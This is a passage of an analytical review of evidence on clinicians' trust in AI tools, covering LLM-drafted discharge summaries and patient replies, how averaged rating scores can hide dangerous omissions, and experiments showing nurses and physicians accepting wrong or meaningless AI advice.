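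Hospitalists also rated the AI summaries as potentially more harmful overall, with an average score of 0.84 against 0.36 for the physicians' summaries. Both averages are below 1, the point on the scale for distress or inconvenience. Six errors in the AI summaries and five in the physicians' could have caused permanent harm or worse, and ten of those eleven were omissions.

Despite the extra errors, the overall quality ratings were nearly the same, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for the physicians (p = 0.21). That average combines reviewers who had checked for errors with reviewers who had not:

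| Reviewers | Checked for errors | AI summaries | Physicians' summaries | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hospitalists | Yes | 3.76 | 4.04 | 0.007 |
| 3 primary care physicians | No | 3.17 | 3.29 | 0.59 |
| 5 nursing-facility physicians | No | 3.89 | 3.67 | 0.054 |
| All 22 | | 3.67 | 3.77 | 0.21 |

The hospitalists, who had read the record and knew about the errors, rated the AI summaries lower. The nursing-facility physicians tended to rate them higher, and the combined figure was a tie. "Equal quality" therefore fairly describes the average, but not the hospitalists' opinion.

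Checking for errors may not be the whole explanation, because hospitalists write discharge summaries themselves and may want more detail in them than the physicians who receive them do. Separating the two explanations would take a study in which some hospitalists checked the record and others didn't. The hospitalists' penalty was also small, at 0.28 of a point. They may have been too lenient, or they may have judged most of the extra errors trivial, which would fit their low harm ratings.

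Both groups of physicians, including those who did not check the record, rated the AI summaries as less comprehensive, probably because they could compare them with the physician-written versions. A doctor who signs an AI draft in ordinary work has no second version to compare it with. Ratings from paired studies, including the Dutch one, may therefore overstate how readily clinicians would notice an omission in practice.

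In the preprint's table, reviewers preferred the physician's summary 195 times and the AI's 143 times, with 62 ties. But according to the abstract of the journal version, *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), they preferred the two kinds of summary equally (χ² = 5.2, p = 0.27). A chi-squared test of whether the three groups of reviewers differed from one another in their preferences gives the same values when run on the preprint's table. A non-significant result on that test does not show that reviewers liked both kinds equally.

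If reviewers had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 195 to 143 would occur by chance about once in 200 times. This figure is rough because it treats the verdicts as independent, although each reviewer gave many. Among hospitalists alone, the split was 104 to 64. Reviewers therefore probably preferred the physicians' summaries, most clearly the hospitalists, who had looked for errors.

### Replies to patients

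Many clinics also use language models to draft replies to patients' messages in online portals. In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 studies of such drafts, nearly all of which used models from 2022 to 2024. Reviewers in these studies generally found the drafts empathetic and about as good as clinicians' own replies.

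Some drafts were dangerous even though average ratings were good. One of the reviewed studies, by Chen and colleagues (2024), used GPT-4 to answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists assessed the drafts and found that about 7% carried a risk of severe harm or death. The physicians still reported that the AI made them more efficient. A tool can save time on most messages and be dangerous on a few, so readers can't infer the 7% from the efficiency rating.

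Clinicians can also rate a reply well on separate qualities but judge it unacceptable overall. In Scott and colleagues (2024), five urologists assessed GPT-3.5's replies to 100 patient messages. They generally found the replies accurate and easy to understand, with little potential for harm, but considered only 47% of them acceptable. The replies scored lower on completeness and helpfulness, so a reply could presumably be accurate, clear and low-risk but still fail to answer the patient.

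Clinicians have been harder to please in practice than the ratings suggest. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports the same favourable ratings, but it also reports that in real-world pilots few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all the drafts needed editing. In the pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of drafts in one health system and a mean of 20% in another. In a third, where GPT-4 wrote the drafts, they sent only 2.6% with minimal or no edits.

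Low use of the drafts need not mean that clinicians were catching errors. AI drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies, and some clinicians may just have wanted something shorter. The physicians in a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) kept the pleasantries from the drafts while changing the substance, and some found the tone too nice. Low use does show that a favourable rating poorly predicts what clinicians will do with a draft. Ratings also cannot show whether a busy physician would have caught the dangerous 7% of drafts, because the oncologists who found them had been asked to judge harm.

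### How one score can hide a serious error

An overall score can hide a dangerous error even when the reviewer finds it. Suppose a reviewer scores two discharge letters on five qualities. Letter 1, written by a physician, rambles and contains three harmless mistakes, such as the wrong ward number. Letter 2, written by an AI, is well written and contains one error, an instruction to stop a blood thinner that the patient needs.

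| | Letter 1 | Letter 2, error noticed | Letter 2, error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Conciseness | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Coherence | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Readability | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Number of errors | 3 | 1 | 0 found |

If a document's score is the average of its ratings on five qualities, a reviewer who notices an error and takes three points off for correctness lowers the score by only 0.6. A letter with an error that could kill the patient can therefore still score higher than one that gets the ward number wrong.

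Three of the five qualities in this example concern how well the letter is written. A language model is likely to do well on those whether or not its facts are right, so the more of them a form includes, the less an error lowers the average score. (Fluent writing may also make readers less suspicious, but averaging favours the AI even if it doesn't.) AI text does not always score higher on style. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024), the AI's notes scored lower than physicians' notes for readability (4.00 against 4.64), correctness (4.52 against 4.90) and patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). Averaging these scores would have correctly ranked the physicians' notes higher, because the AI's notes were both less accurate and less readable.

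An omission can also gain points on the scoring form, because it makes a letter shorter, and a reviewer may give back for conciseness the points she took off for completeness. This may be what happened in Groningen, where the AI summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204. The AI summaries' median score was half a point lower for completeness and half a point higher for conciseness, and the median totals were the same. Mehri and colleagues treated totals less than 2 points apart as equivalent, so a summary that scored 4 for completeness because it left out one drug would count as equivalent to a perfect one.

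A simple count of errors avoids the problem of style but treats all errors as equally important. Letter 2 is also better by that measure, with one error against three.

Averaging the harm ratings of a letter's errors can make a worse letter look safer. On the 0-to-7 scale that Williams and colleagues used, the blood thinner error might score 7. If Letter 2 also had two harmless mistakes, its average would fall from 7 to 2.3.

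The San Francisco results show a mild version of this. The average harm per error was 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians, and the preprint describes the summaries as comparable in safety. But the AI made more errors, so its harm scores add up to about 3.9 points per summary, compared with 2.4 for the physicians. The sum is crude because it counts a death as only seven times as bad as an inconvenience, but the hospitalists' own overall harm ratings were also higher for the AI.

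A hospital that evaluates a tool usually averages the scores again across all the letters it sampled. Suppose the AI's letters would each score 4.8 without errors, but one in 50 contains an error like the one in Letter 2. If reviewers notice every error, those letters score 4.2 and the hospital's average falls from 4.80 to 4.79. If they miss every error, the average stays at 4.80.

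## Does trust fall when the AI's advice is wrong?

Clinicians trust AI advice somewhat less when it is wrong, at least when they can judge it against the case in front of them. But in an experiment with nurses and physicians, they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. In two other experiments, physicians could discover the AI's mistake only by comparing how their patients fared, and on average they kept believing the AI.

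### Twenty-one cases with feedback

In the first of these, a vignette experiment, Choudhury and colleagues gave GPT-4 a medical textbook from 2010 and had it draft 42 short cases about common adult complaints, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation. Where the design called for wrong advice, GPT-4 also wrote a deliberately incorrect alternative. A physician then confirmed that each piece of advice was correct or incorrect as intended.

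The 68 participants were 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians, and more than half had over ten years' experience. The researchers split the cases into two series of 21 and randomly assigned 34 people to each. In both series, the advice was right in 10 cases and wrong in 11.

After each case, participants learned whether the advice had been right. They gained 10 points for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost 10 points for doing the opposite. By the end of the session, every participant had therefore learned of 11 errors in the advice.

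In both series, the tool's first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In series A, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 rose from 5.04 on the first case to 5.38 on the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 on the fifth. In series B, it was 4.80 on the first case and 3.54 on the fifth. Participants gave these ratings before they saw the feedback, so many of them had presumably noticed that the advice fitted the case badly. Even so, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the wrong recommendation.

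### How far trust fell

Across all 21 cases, trust in wrong advice was 0.77 points lower than trust in right advice (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), as estimated by a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between cases. For a nurse with ten years' experience or less who is halfway through series A and found the case easy, the model predicts a trust rating of 4.80 for right advice and about 4.02 for wrong advice. Both ratings are about half a point lower if the nurse found the case harder.

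The midpoint of the scale is 4, so this nurse is neutral about the wrong advice rather than distrustful of it. We should expect someone who is neutral about a recommendation, and has to accept or reject it, to accept it about half the time. People who trusted wrong advice less didn't necessarily distrust it, which would explain why they still accepted half of it.

The errors may also not be the only cause of the 0.77. Each case came with only right or only wrong advice, so the cases with wrong advice could have been less clear or less familiar. A cleaner test would show everyone the same case, with right advice for half of the participants and wrong advice for the rest.

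Participants seemed to distinguish right from wrong advice less well on harder cases, where the gap between their trust in right and wrong advice was about 0.33 points smaller. This would be worrying if it held up, because clinicians most need good advice on hard cases. The gap was larger among people with more than ten years' experience. Choudhury and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses, since 68 people are too few to establish them.

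Before the first case, participants also rated their trust in AI in general, at an average of 4.37 out of 7. These ratings barely predicted how much they trusted individual recommendations. Each extra point of general trust went with 0.07 points more trust in a recommendation (confidence interval −0.11 to 0.26), after adjustment for other characteristics, including whether participants wanted to use AI in their practice, which did predict higher trust. The two attitudes probably overlap, so the 0.07 may understate the role of general trust. Still, a hospital that asks its staff how much they trust AI may learn little about how they will rate the next recommendation.

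### Trust over the whole session

Trust fell as the errors added up, by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point between the first case and the last. But the whole decline came from series A, where trust fell by about 1.1 points over the session. In series B, the estimated change per case was close to zero (0.004, confidence interval −0.022 to 0.030).

The participants in series B therefore resemble the doctor who still trusts a tool after finding an error in it, although they had the errors pointed out to them. The tool in the experiment also deserved less trust than most, since its advice was wrong more often than right.

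It isn't clear why the two series differed. They contained different cases, the errors came at different points after the eighth case, and only series B had a time limit (45 seconds per case). Choudhury and colleagues did not vary these features separately, so they can't say which one mattered.

Each extra point of trust in one recommendation was also associated with 0.27 points more trust in the next. Participants may have carried over their impression of the tool from case to case, but some people also tend to give higher ratings than others, and the researchers couldn't separate these two explanations.

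### What participants accepted

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16.5%). The tool was right 48% of the time, and participants accepted 66% of its advice overall.

Participants accepted right advice much more often than wrong advice, so they were not accepting it blindly. They also did better than a fixed rule would have, making the right choice in 66% of cases, whereas rejecting all the advice would have been right in 52%. But the repeated feedback about errors did not make them very wary. On the 17th case, where the advice was right in both series, 53 of the 68 accepted it.

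Fifty of the rejections were choices that participants in series B left blank. The researchers counted these as rejections because they assumed that anyone who trusted the advice would have accepted it in time. That assumption is questionable, because the choice came before the trust items on the screen, and the participants who left it blank still had time to complete every trust item.

Without the blanks, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.1% of right ones. Leaving out the blanks hardly changes the acceptance rate for wrong recommendations, which would be only 53% even if all 24 of their blanks had been acceptances. The rejection rate for right recommendations depends more on how the researchers treated the blanks, so the 16.5% figure is probably too high.

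The averages can't show whether anyone accepted advice they doubted. Suppose 34 nurses rate their trust in a wrong recommendation. Half give it 6 out of 7 and accept it, and the other half give it 2 and reject it. Average trust is 4 and half the nurses accept the advice, but everyone acted on their own opinion, and those who accepted it had missed the error.

Something like this may well have happened. Trust scores varied widely, with 27% at 6 or above and 18% at 2 or below. The score also included how likely people were to act on the advice, which would tend to align it with their choices. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that anyone recognised an error before accepting it. A table of each person's choice against their rating would help settle this.

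As a group, the nurses had lower trust, but their acceptance of wrong advice stayed high. It is unknown how many individual nurses had doubts and followed the advice anyway.

A nurse who missed an error may have lacked the knowledge to catch it, since registered nurses don't usually diagnose patients or prescribe treatment independently. Nobody recorded what the participants would have decided without the AI, so an accepted error might reflect automation bias or be the answer the nurse would have given anyway. But bad advice can affect physicians as well. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which flawed GPT-4o suggestions lowered the diagnostic reasoning scores of physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

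Some participants may not have been clinicians. They came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their licences or employers. The analysis includes 68 of the 113 people who took part. The panel company did not provide enough information to show how many of the other 45 were ineligible and how many had not finished the survey.

### What the rates would mean for a better tool

Hospitals are unlikely to knowingly buy a tool that is wrong in 11 of 21 cases. If clinicians behaved the same way with a tool that is right 95% of the time, they would accept 50% of its wrong recommendations and reject 16.5% of its right ones.

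| Per 1,000 recommendations | Tool in the experiment, 48% right | Invented tool, 95% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 476 | 950 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 78 | 156 |
| Wrong recommendations | 524 | 50 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 262 | 25 |
| Share of accepted advice that is wrong | 40% | 3% |

With the better tool, clinicians accept 25 wrong recommendations, about a tenth as many as before, although they are no better at spotting errors. They also reject about 156 correct ones. About six in seven of their rejections are now mistaken because the tool gives so little wrong advice.

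Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A clinician who accepted every recommendation would accept all 50 wrong ones. Her more sceptical colleague would reject 25 of those but also 156 correct ones. That may be worthwhile if a rejection means that she orders another blood test and reaches the same diagnosis an hour later, but not if it means that 156 patients go without a treatment they need.

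The real numbers would probably differ, because people adapt to the tool they have. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), research on diagnostic automation generally finds that people depend on it more as its reliability rises, though by less than the rise warrants. Clinicians using a tool that is right 95% of the time would probably reject fewer than 156 right recommendations and accept more than 25 wrong ones. If they rejected 5% of right advice and accepted 80% of wrong advice, for example, they would reject about 48 right recommendations and accept about 40 wrong ones. Nobody has measured those two rates, but the example shows how easily the balance between the two errors could shift.

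The tool in the experiment was also unusually inaccurate, as it was right only 48% of the time. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an automated aid may do more harm than good once its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. The experiment's results may not predict well how people behave with a tool that is well above that threshold.

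In a clinic, no one tells clinicians after each decision whether the AI was right. Without that feedback, they might be less alert to errors, or they might be more cautious because a patient could be harmed. In the experiment, participants lost 10 points whether they accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice, so they had no reason to treat one mistake as worse than the other. They also had to accept or reject each recommendation as a whole, whereas a doctor can accept the diagnosis but change the drug, or wait for a test result.

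Expertise matters too. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues mostly kept to their own judgement rather than the AI's advice, perhaps because classifying skin images was their specialty. The wrong advice in the experiment came from GPT-4, which had been told to produce it. A good current tool's errors might be harder to spot, because improvements would remove the obvious ones first. The figures of 25 and 156 are best read as an illustration of how a tool's accuracy changes the mix of mistakes, not as a forecast.

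### When only outcomes reveal the error

The nurses and physicians in the vignette experiment could compare the advice with the symptoms, but some errors can't be caught this way. For example, if an AI tool predicts that a drug will work better in one group of patients than in another, a doctor has to see what happens to the patients to find out whether the prediction is true.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such outcomes. They recruited physicians through Prolific, an online survey platform, and analysed data from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. All said they worked as doctors, with an average of 13 years' experience in the first experiment and 11 in the second. The researchers relied only on these self-reports and the platform's filter to establish this.

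Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. Physicians learned from the instructions that the treatment was still under development and that an AI had classified each patient as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to it. The 30 patients of each kind appeared in random order. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the treatment and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

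No AI model produced the classification. The labels meant nothing, because the researchers had programmed the treatment to work equally well or badly whatever the label.

A doctor can't tell whether a treatment works by counting the treated patients who recover, since some would have recovered anyway. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard calculation, which subtracts the recovery rate among untreated patients from the rate among treated ones.

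| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered | Effect of the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, both labels | 70% | 20% | 50 percentage points |
| Second experiment, both labels | 70% | 70% | None |

A physician who treated all 60 patients would see about 42 of them recover in either experiment. She could not tell the useful treatment from the useless one, because she would have no untreated patients for comparison.

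Wanting to help patients can make it harder for doctors to judge whether their actions work. Matute and colleagues report that people trying to produce as many good outcomes as possible tend to act often, which leaves them with few untreated cases for comparison. Participants in other experiments correctly recognised that their actions had no effect, but they had been told to test for an effect and to act in only about half of the cases.

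### How selective treatment hides the mistake

The AI's labels also make the comparison harder, because they encourage physicians to treat one group more than the other. In the first experiment, physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled as highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled as having low sensitivity. The table shows roughly what a physician treating patients at those average rates would have seen, rounded to whole patients.

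| AI's label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 27 | 19 | 3 | 1 | 20 of 30 |
| Lowly sensitive | 17 | 12 | 13 | 3 | 15 of 30 |

The patients the AI labeled "highly sensitive" recovered more often only because the physician treated more of them. Among treated patients, the recovery rate was about 70% in both groups (19 of 27 and 12 of 17). By following the label, the physician produced evidence that seemed to support it.

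In the second experiment, where the treatment did nothing, about 21 of the 30 patients with each label recovered. But physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients about twice as often, so they saw about 16 of them recover after treatment, compared with 8 of the others. Matute and colleagues note that people give extra weight to cases in which a supposed cause and the desired result occur together. A doctor who remembers her treatment successes will therefore remember twice as many from the group the AI favoured.

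### What the physicians concluded

At the end, physicians rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
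| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians thought the treatment worked better in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also missed that the treatment did not work at all.

Physicians in the first experiment then rated the reliability of the AI's classification. Although the labels carried no information, the average rating was 3.65 out of 5, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Vinas and colleagues did not ask this question in the second experiment, so its results show that physicians acted on the labels but do not show what they thought of the AI.

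The researchers dropped the question because the ratings had not predicted what physicians did. Physicians who rated the AI as unreliable favoured the "highly sensitive" patients about as strongly as those who rated it as reliable. An experiment with about a hundred people could miss a weak link between ratings and behaviour, but a hospital could not have used these physicians' answers to tell which of them were following the labels.

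### Was it a mistake to believe the AI?

The physicians had some reason to believe the labels. Vinas and colleagues concede that physicians learn to work with established classifications and to overrule them only with good reason. The disease was fictitious, so these physicians knew nothing about it, and they may have assumed that somebody had validated the AI.

Sixty patients also provide little evidence. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, identical observed recovery rates are compatible with a true difference of up to about 28 percentage points (a rough 95% margin). In the first experiment, physicians rated the treatment about 18 points more effective in one group than in the other. A careful statistician who initially trusted the AI could have seen the same patients and still believed that the treatment was somewhat more effective in that group.

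The physicians' ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse. Across all 60 patients, the evidence was compatible with a true benefit of up to about 23 percentage points, but physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other.

Some physicians may have understood the question differently. A physician who reads "how effective is the treatment?" as "what share of treated patients recover?" would answer 70, which is close to the average ratings for "highly sensitive" patients in both experiments. This reading could explain why those ratings were so high, but not why ratings were about 20 points lower for the other group, because 70% of treated patients recovered there too.

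Selective treatment does not fully explain that difference either. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) reports earlier experiments that gave the same task to people who were not physicians, without attributing the labels to an AI. In one experiment with 99 internet users, everyone had enough money to treat all 60 patients, but the researchers told some participants that the budget was very large and others that it was very tight. Those told it was large treated patients with either label about equally often, but still rated the drug as less effective in patients with the unfavourable label. They seem to have relied on the label despite having seen fairly balanced evidence.

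Participants with the "tight" budget gave the drug to fewer patients with the unfavourable label than participants with the "large" budget did, and rated it as less effective in those patients. The difference in how often the two groups treated these patients accounted for the difference in their ratings. So a label can mislead people both by changing which patients they treat and by changing how they interpret the results.

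More experience might not correct the mistake quickly. Matute and colleagues report that people still believed in nonexistent effects whether they had seen 50 cases or 100. Explaining the method may not help much either. *Instructing participants about the random assignment of patients* found that telling people treatment was assigned at random did not weaken such beliefs.

Learning is harder in some ways in a real clinic. These physicians saw each result immediately, even for patients they had left untreated. A doctor in practice may wait months for an outcome and may never hear about patients who went elsewhere. But she also has the patient's history, test results and her own knowledge of the disease, any of which might make her doubt a wrong classification sooner. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying their results to real decisions.

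The physicians in the first experiment missed the AI's error while their trust was moderately high. If they had been more sceptical, they might have rated the AI lower, but they would not have learned from scepticism alone that treated patients recovered equally often under both labels. They needed someone to show them the recovery rates side by side, with enough untreated patients in each group for a fair comparison.

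## Why would clinicians trust a tool after seeing it fail?

The physicians in the sensitivity-label experiments kept believing the AI because they didn't recognize its mistake. By contrast, a doctor who corrects a wrong dose knows the tool erred, yet she may still agree on the hospital's survey that she trusts it. The tool may deserve that trust, but she could also agree because of a lack of time, enthusiasm for the technology, faith in her own checking, the look of the output, the wording of the question or fear of a lawsuit.

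Strong and colleagues report studies in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw the AI fail, even though it was performing within the expected range. So whatever maintains trust after an error must be stronger for some clinicians or tools than for others.

### Too little time to check

Careful checking can use up most of the time a drafting tool saves. Suppose a discharge letter takes 10 minutes to write, and an AI draft takes 2 minutes to read or 8 to read and check against the record. Checking every statement then cuts the time saved from 8 minutes to 2. AHRQ notes the irony that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get the promised relief. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, a few participants had already seen colleagues over-rely on AI, partly because it was so easy to click and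 move on.

If workload matters, the same clinicians should rely on AI more when they are rushed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an estimate from an image-analysis algorithm. In each round, half the images had a 10-second countdown.

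Reliance, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). This small increase may have been sensible, because the experts were less accurate on their own when rushed. Their average error when working alone was 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it.

The countdown did not make harmful reliance more common. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum tumour content for a type of DNA test. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its incorrect estimate, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because people rarely give the same estimate twice and the experts never repeated the task without help.

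In those 38 cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the errors varied so much that a gap of 8 points between two groups of 19 could easily be due to chance.

Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. In the vignette experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, and those without a limit accepted 49.5%. The two groups saw different cases, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not suggest a large effect.

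None of these comparisons shows that being rushed makes clinicians trust a tool more. The vignette experiment also found lower trust on harder cases, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people came to trust whatever relieved them. (A hard case is not the same as a busy day, though, and a nurse who is unsure of the diagnosis also has less basis for judging the advice.)

Relief from paperwork might still make errors easier to forgive. The regular chatbot users in the Romanian survey estimated that they saved 26 minutes of documentation a day, and Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that some of them accept occasional errors in return for the time saved. But after the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable, users and non-users did not clearly differ in documentation burden (4.8 points lower among users on a 100-point scale, 95% confidence interval from 12.1 lower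 to 2.6 higher) or in emotional exhaustion. This result is hard to interpret because two opposite effects could cancel out. Overworked people may be quicker to take up a chatbot, which would make users look more burdened, but the chatbot may then reduce their burden.

Some tools appeal to clinicians mainly for reasons other than saving time. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 staff at two Danish emergency departments in June and July 2025 about RB Fracture, software that draws a red box around a suspected fracture on an X-ray. Very few gave saving time as a key reason for using it, and only 24 agreed that it made finding fractures quicker. The software took about eight minutes to give a result, and a clinician might have decided by then.

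### Wanting the tool to work

People tend to judge evidence leniently when it supports what they hope is true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A doctor who campaigned for her clinic to buy an AI scribe might dismiss a symptom it invented as an early fault that will be fixed, while a sceptical colleague might take the same error as proof that the scribe is useless.

For *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. In January 2025 the clinic had introduced Lunit INSIGHT CXR, software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Several doctors accepted the software as it was because they expected it to improve. A doctor with that attitude can treat an error as a fault of the current version and remain confident in the technology. Another doctor sounded more resigned and said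 he had to embrace AI because he couldn't "change the tide". He might keep using a tool after an error without wanting to believe in it.

Before the first case in the vignette experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like to use AI in their practice. Each extra point was associated with 0.39 points more trust in the average recommendation (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.67). The model predicts a difference of about 1.6 points between the least and the most willing participants, roughly twice the difference in trust between wrong and right advice. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that clinicians' attitudes to AI consistently predicted whether they accepted its recommendations.

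This correlation can't show that enthusiasm causes trust. Participants stated their intention to use AI before they rated the cases, so the ratings can't have caused it, but something else could have caused both. For example, 32 of the 68 participants had used AI in their practice in the previous six months, and a nurse whose tool had worked well would reasonably want to keep using AI and expect its advice to be good, without any wishful thinking. The trust score also includes an item about acting on the recommendation, which overlaps with wanting to use AI. The correlation was clear in only one of the two series of cases, although the difference between the series could be due to chance.

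If motivated reasoning sustains trust, keen participants should be especially lenient towards wrong advice, so their trust should differ less between right and wrong recommendations. Choudhury and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no clear sign of it. However, with 68 people they could have missed a moderate effect, and participants rated their trust before they learned whether the advice was wrong. A better test would be whether keen participants lost less trust after learning of an error from the feedback.

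### Confidence that someone will catch the next error

When a doctor notices a wrong dose and corrects it before anyone is hurt, the error is evidence against the tool, but catching it can also reassure her that she and the tool work well together. Stoiacovici and colleagues suggest that the Romanian users may have believed their own review caught the errors that mattered. They may have been right, but they couldn't tell from the errors they caught how many they had missed.

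A clinician can also believe their trust in a tool is well calibrated when it isn't. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea, recruited mainly among students and early-career professionals, about an AI system of their choice. The questionnaire measured whether they thought their trust matched the system's performance and whether they felt able to judge when to trust it.

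People who trusted their system more also felt better calibrated (standardised coefficient 0.63), and people who felt better calibrated relied on it more (0.60). But someone who rightly distrusts a bad chatbot is also well calibrated, so if feeling calibrated rises with trust, the feeling may partly reflect approval of the system. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed and warns that perceived and actual calibration may differ. The participants were not selected for being clinicians, and answers to one questionnaire tend to correlate simply because the same person gave them in one sitting.

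Experts in the pathology experiment showed a related pattern. Their average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 out of 5 with the AI's help, and those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates had relied on it more. If anything, experts who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it less. The analysis did not separate good advice from bad, so an expert's confidence while using the AI partly reflected how much she had followed its advice, whether or not that advice was right.

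In Singapore, much of the doctors' confidence in the software came from knowing that radiologists would check its results. If the software classified an X-ray as normal, the doctor could send the patient home straight away, but a radiologist still reported on the image by the following day and the clinic could recall the patient. One doctor called this "a safety net for all of us", and another was comfortable trusting the software as a first triage because the radiologist would double-check. The doctors trusted this arrangement because it would probably reveal the software's mistakes, and they would not have accepted the software on its own.

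The clinicians also trusted the institution. Many assumed that the software had passed rigorous testing, and some found it more credible because the organisation and the radiologists supported it. Others had heard from colleagues about its successes, such as a collapsed lung it had detected. This trust can easily persist after an error, because one misread X-ray doesn't show that the hospital failed to test the software.

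Several of these doctors complained that the software found too many abnormalities. Their complaint is consistent with the clinic's figures from May to July 2025, when the software marked 410 of 587 X-rays (70%) as abnormal. In an earlier validation, it had correctly flagged 93.2% of abnormal X-rays and wrongly flagged 28.3% of normal ones. At those rates, about 64% of the clinic's X-rays would have to be abnormal for the software to flag 70%. If the true share was lower, as one might expect in primary care, the software was raising more false alarms than expected from the validation. The doctors adapted by waiting for the radiologist when the software flagged something unclear, and many still valued it for identifying normal X-rays.

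None of this shows how much clinicians' trust depends on expecting someone else to catch the tool's errors. To test this, researchers could tell some clinicians that a colleague will review the output and others that nobody will, then compare their trust after they see an error.

### Output that matches the clinician's own view

Clinicians often judge a tool by whether it agrees with them. The Singapore doctors became more confident in the software when its results matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. Danish staff said the fracture software reinforced their assessments. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians deciding whether to give a patient fluids became more confident in their plan when information from the AI supported it.

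A tool that often agrees with a doctor can keep her trust after an occasional mistake. How much she should conclude from that agreement depends on whether she and the tool make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a tool each judge whether 100 X-rays show a fracture, and each is wrong on 10.

| | Mistakes unrelated | Half of the mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool agree | 82 X-rays | 90 X-rays |
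| They agree and both are wrong | 1 | 5 |
| They disagree and the tool is wrong | 9 | 5 |
| They disagree and the doctor is wrong | 9 | 5 |

In both cases, agreement justifies some extra confidence, because the doctor alone would be wrong on 10 of 100 X-rays. But it justifies much less when her mistakes overlap with the tool's. She also can't tell which column applies to her, because the X-rays they both misread look like successes to her. When they disagree, she may blame the tool for her own mistakes.

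*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found signs of this tendency among pathologists, who followed an AI's estimate more closely when it was near their own first estimate. Time pressure weakened the pattern. The paper suggests that rushed pathologists may accept the AI's answer whether or not it fits their own judgement, and so lose one way of noticing errors.

The Danish survey shows that trust in a tool can depend on its result. Of the 56 respondents, 38 agreed that they trusted the software to detect fractures correctly. 54 felt more confident in their own assessment when the software marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident when it marked nothing, and 21 said they did not.

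A red box shows the clinician where to look, so she can check it in seconds. If there is no box, she has to search the whole image to be sure. Jul and colleagues still found the answers surprising, because developers usually design such software to miss few fractures, even if that means more false alarms. A result with no box should therefore be more reliable than one with a box.

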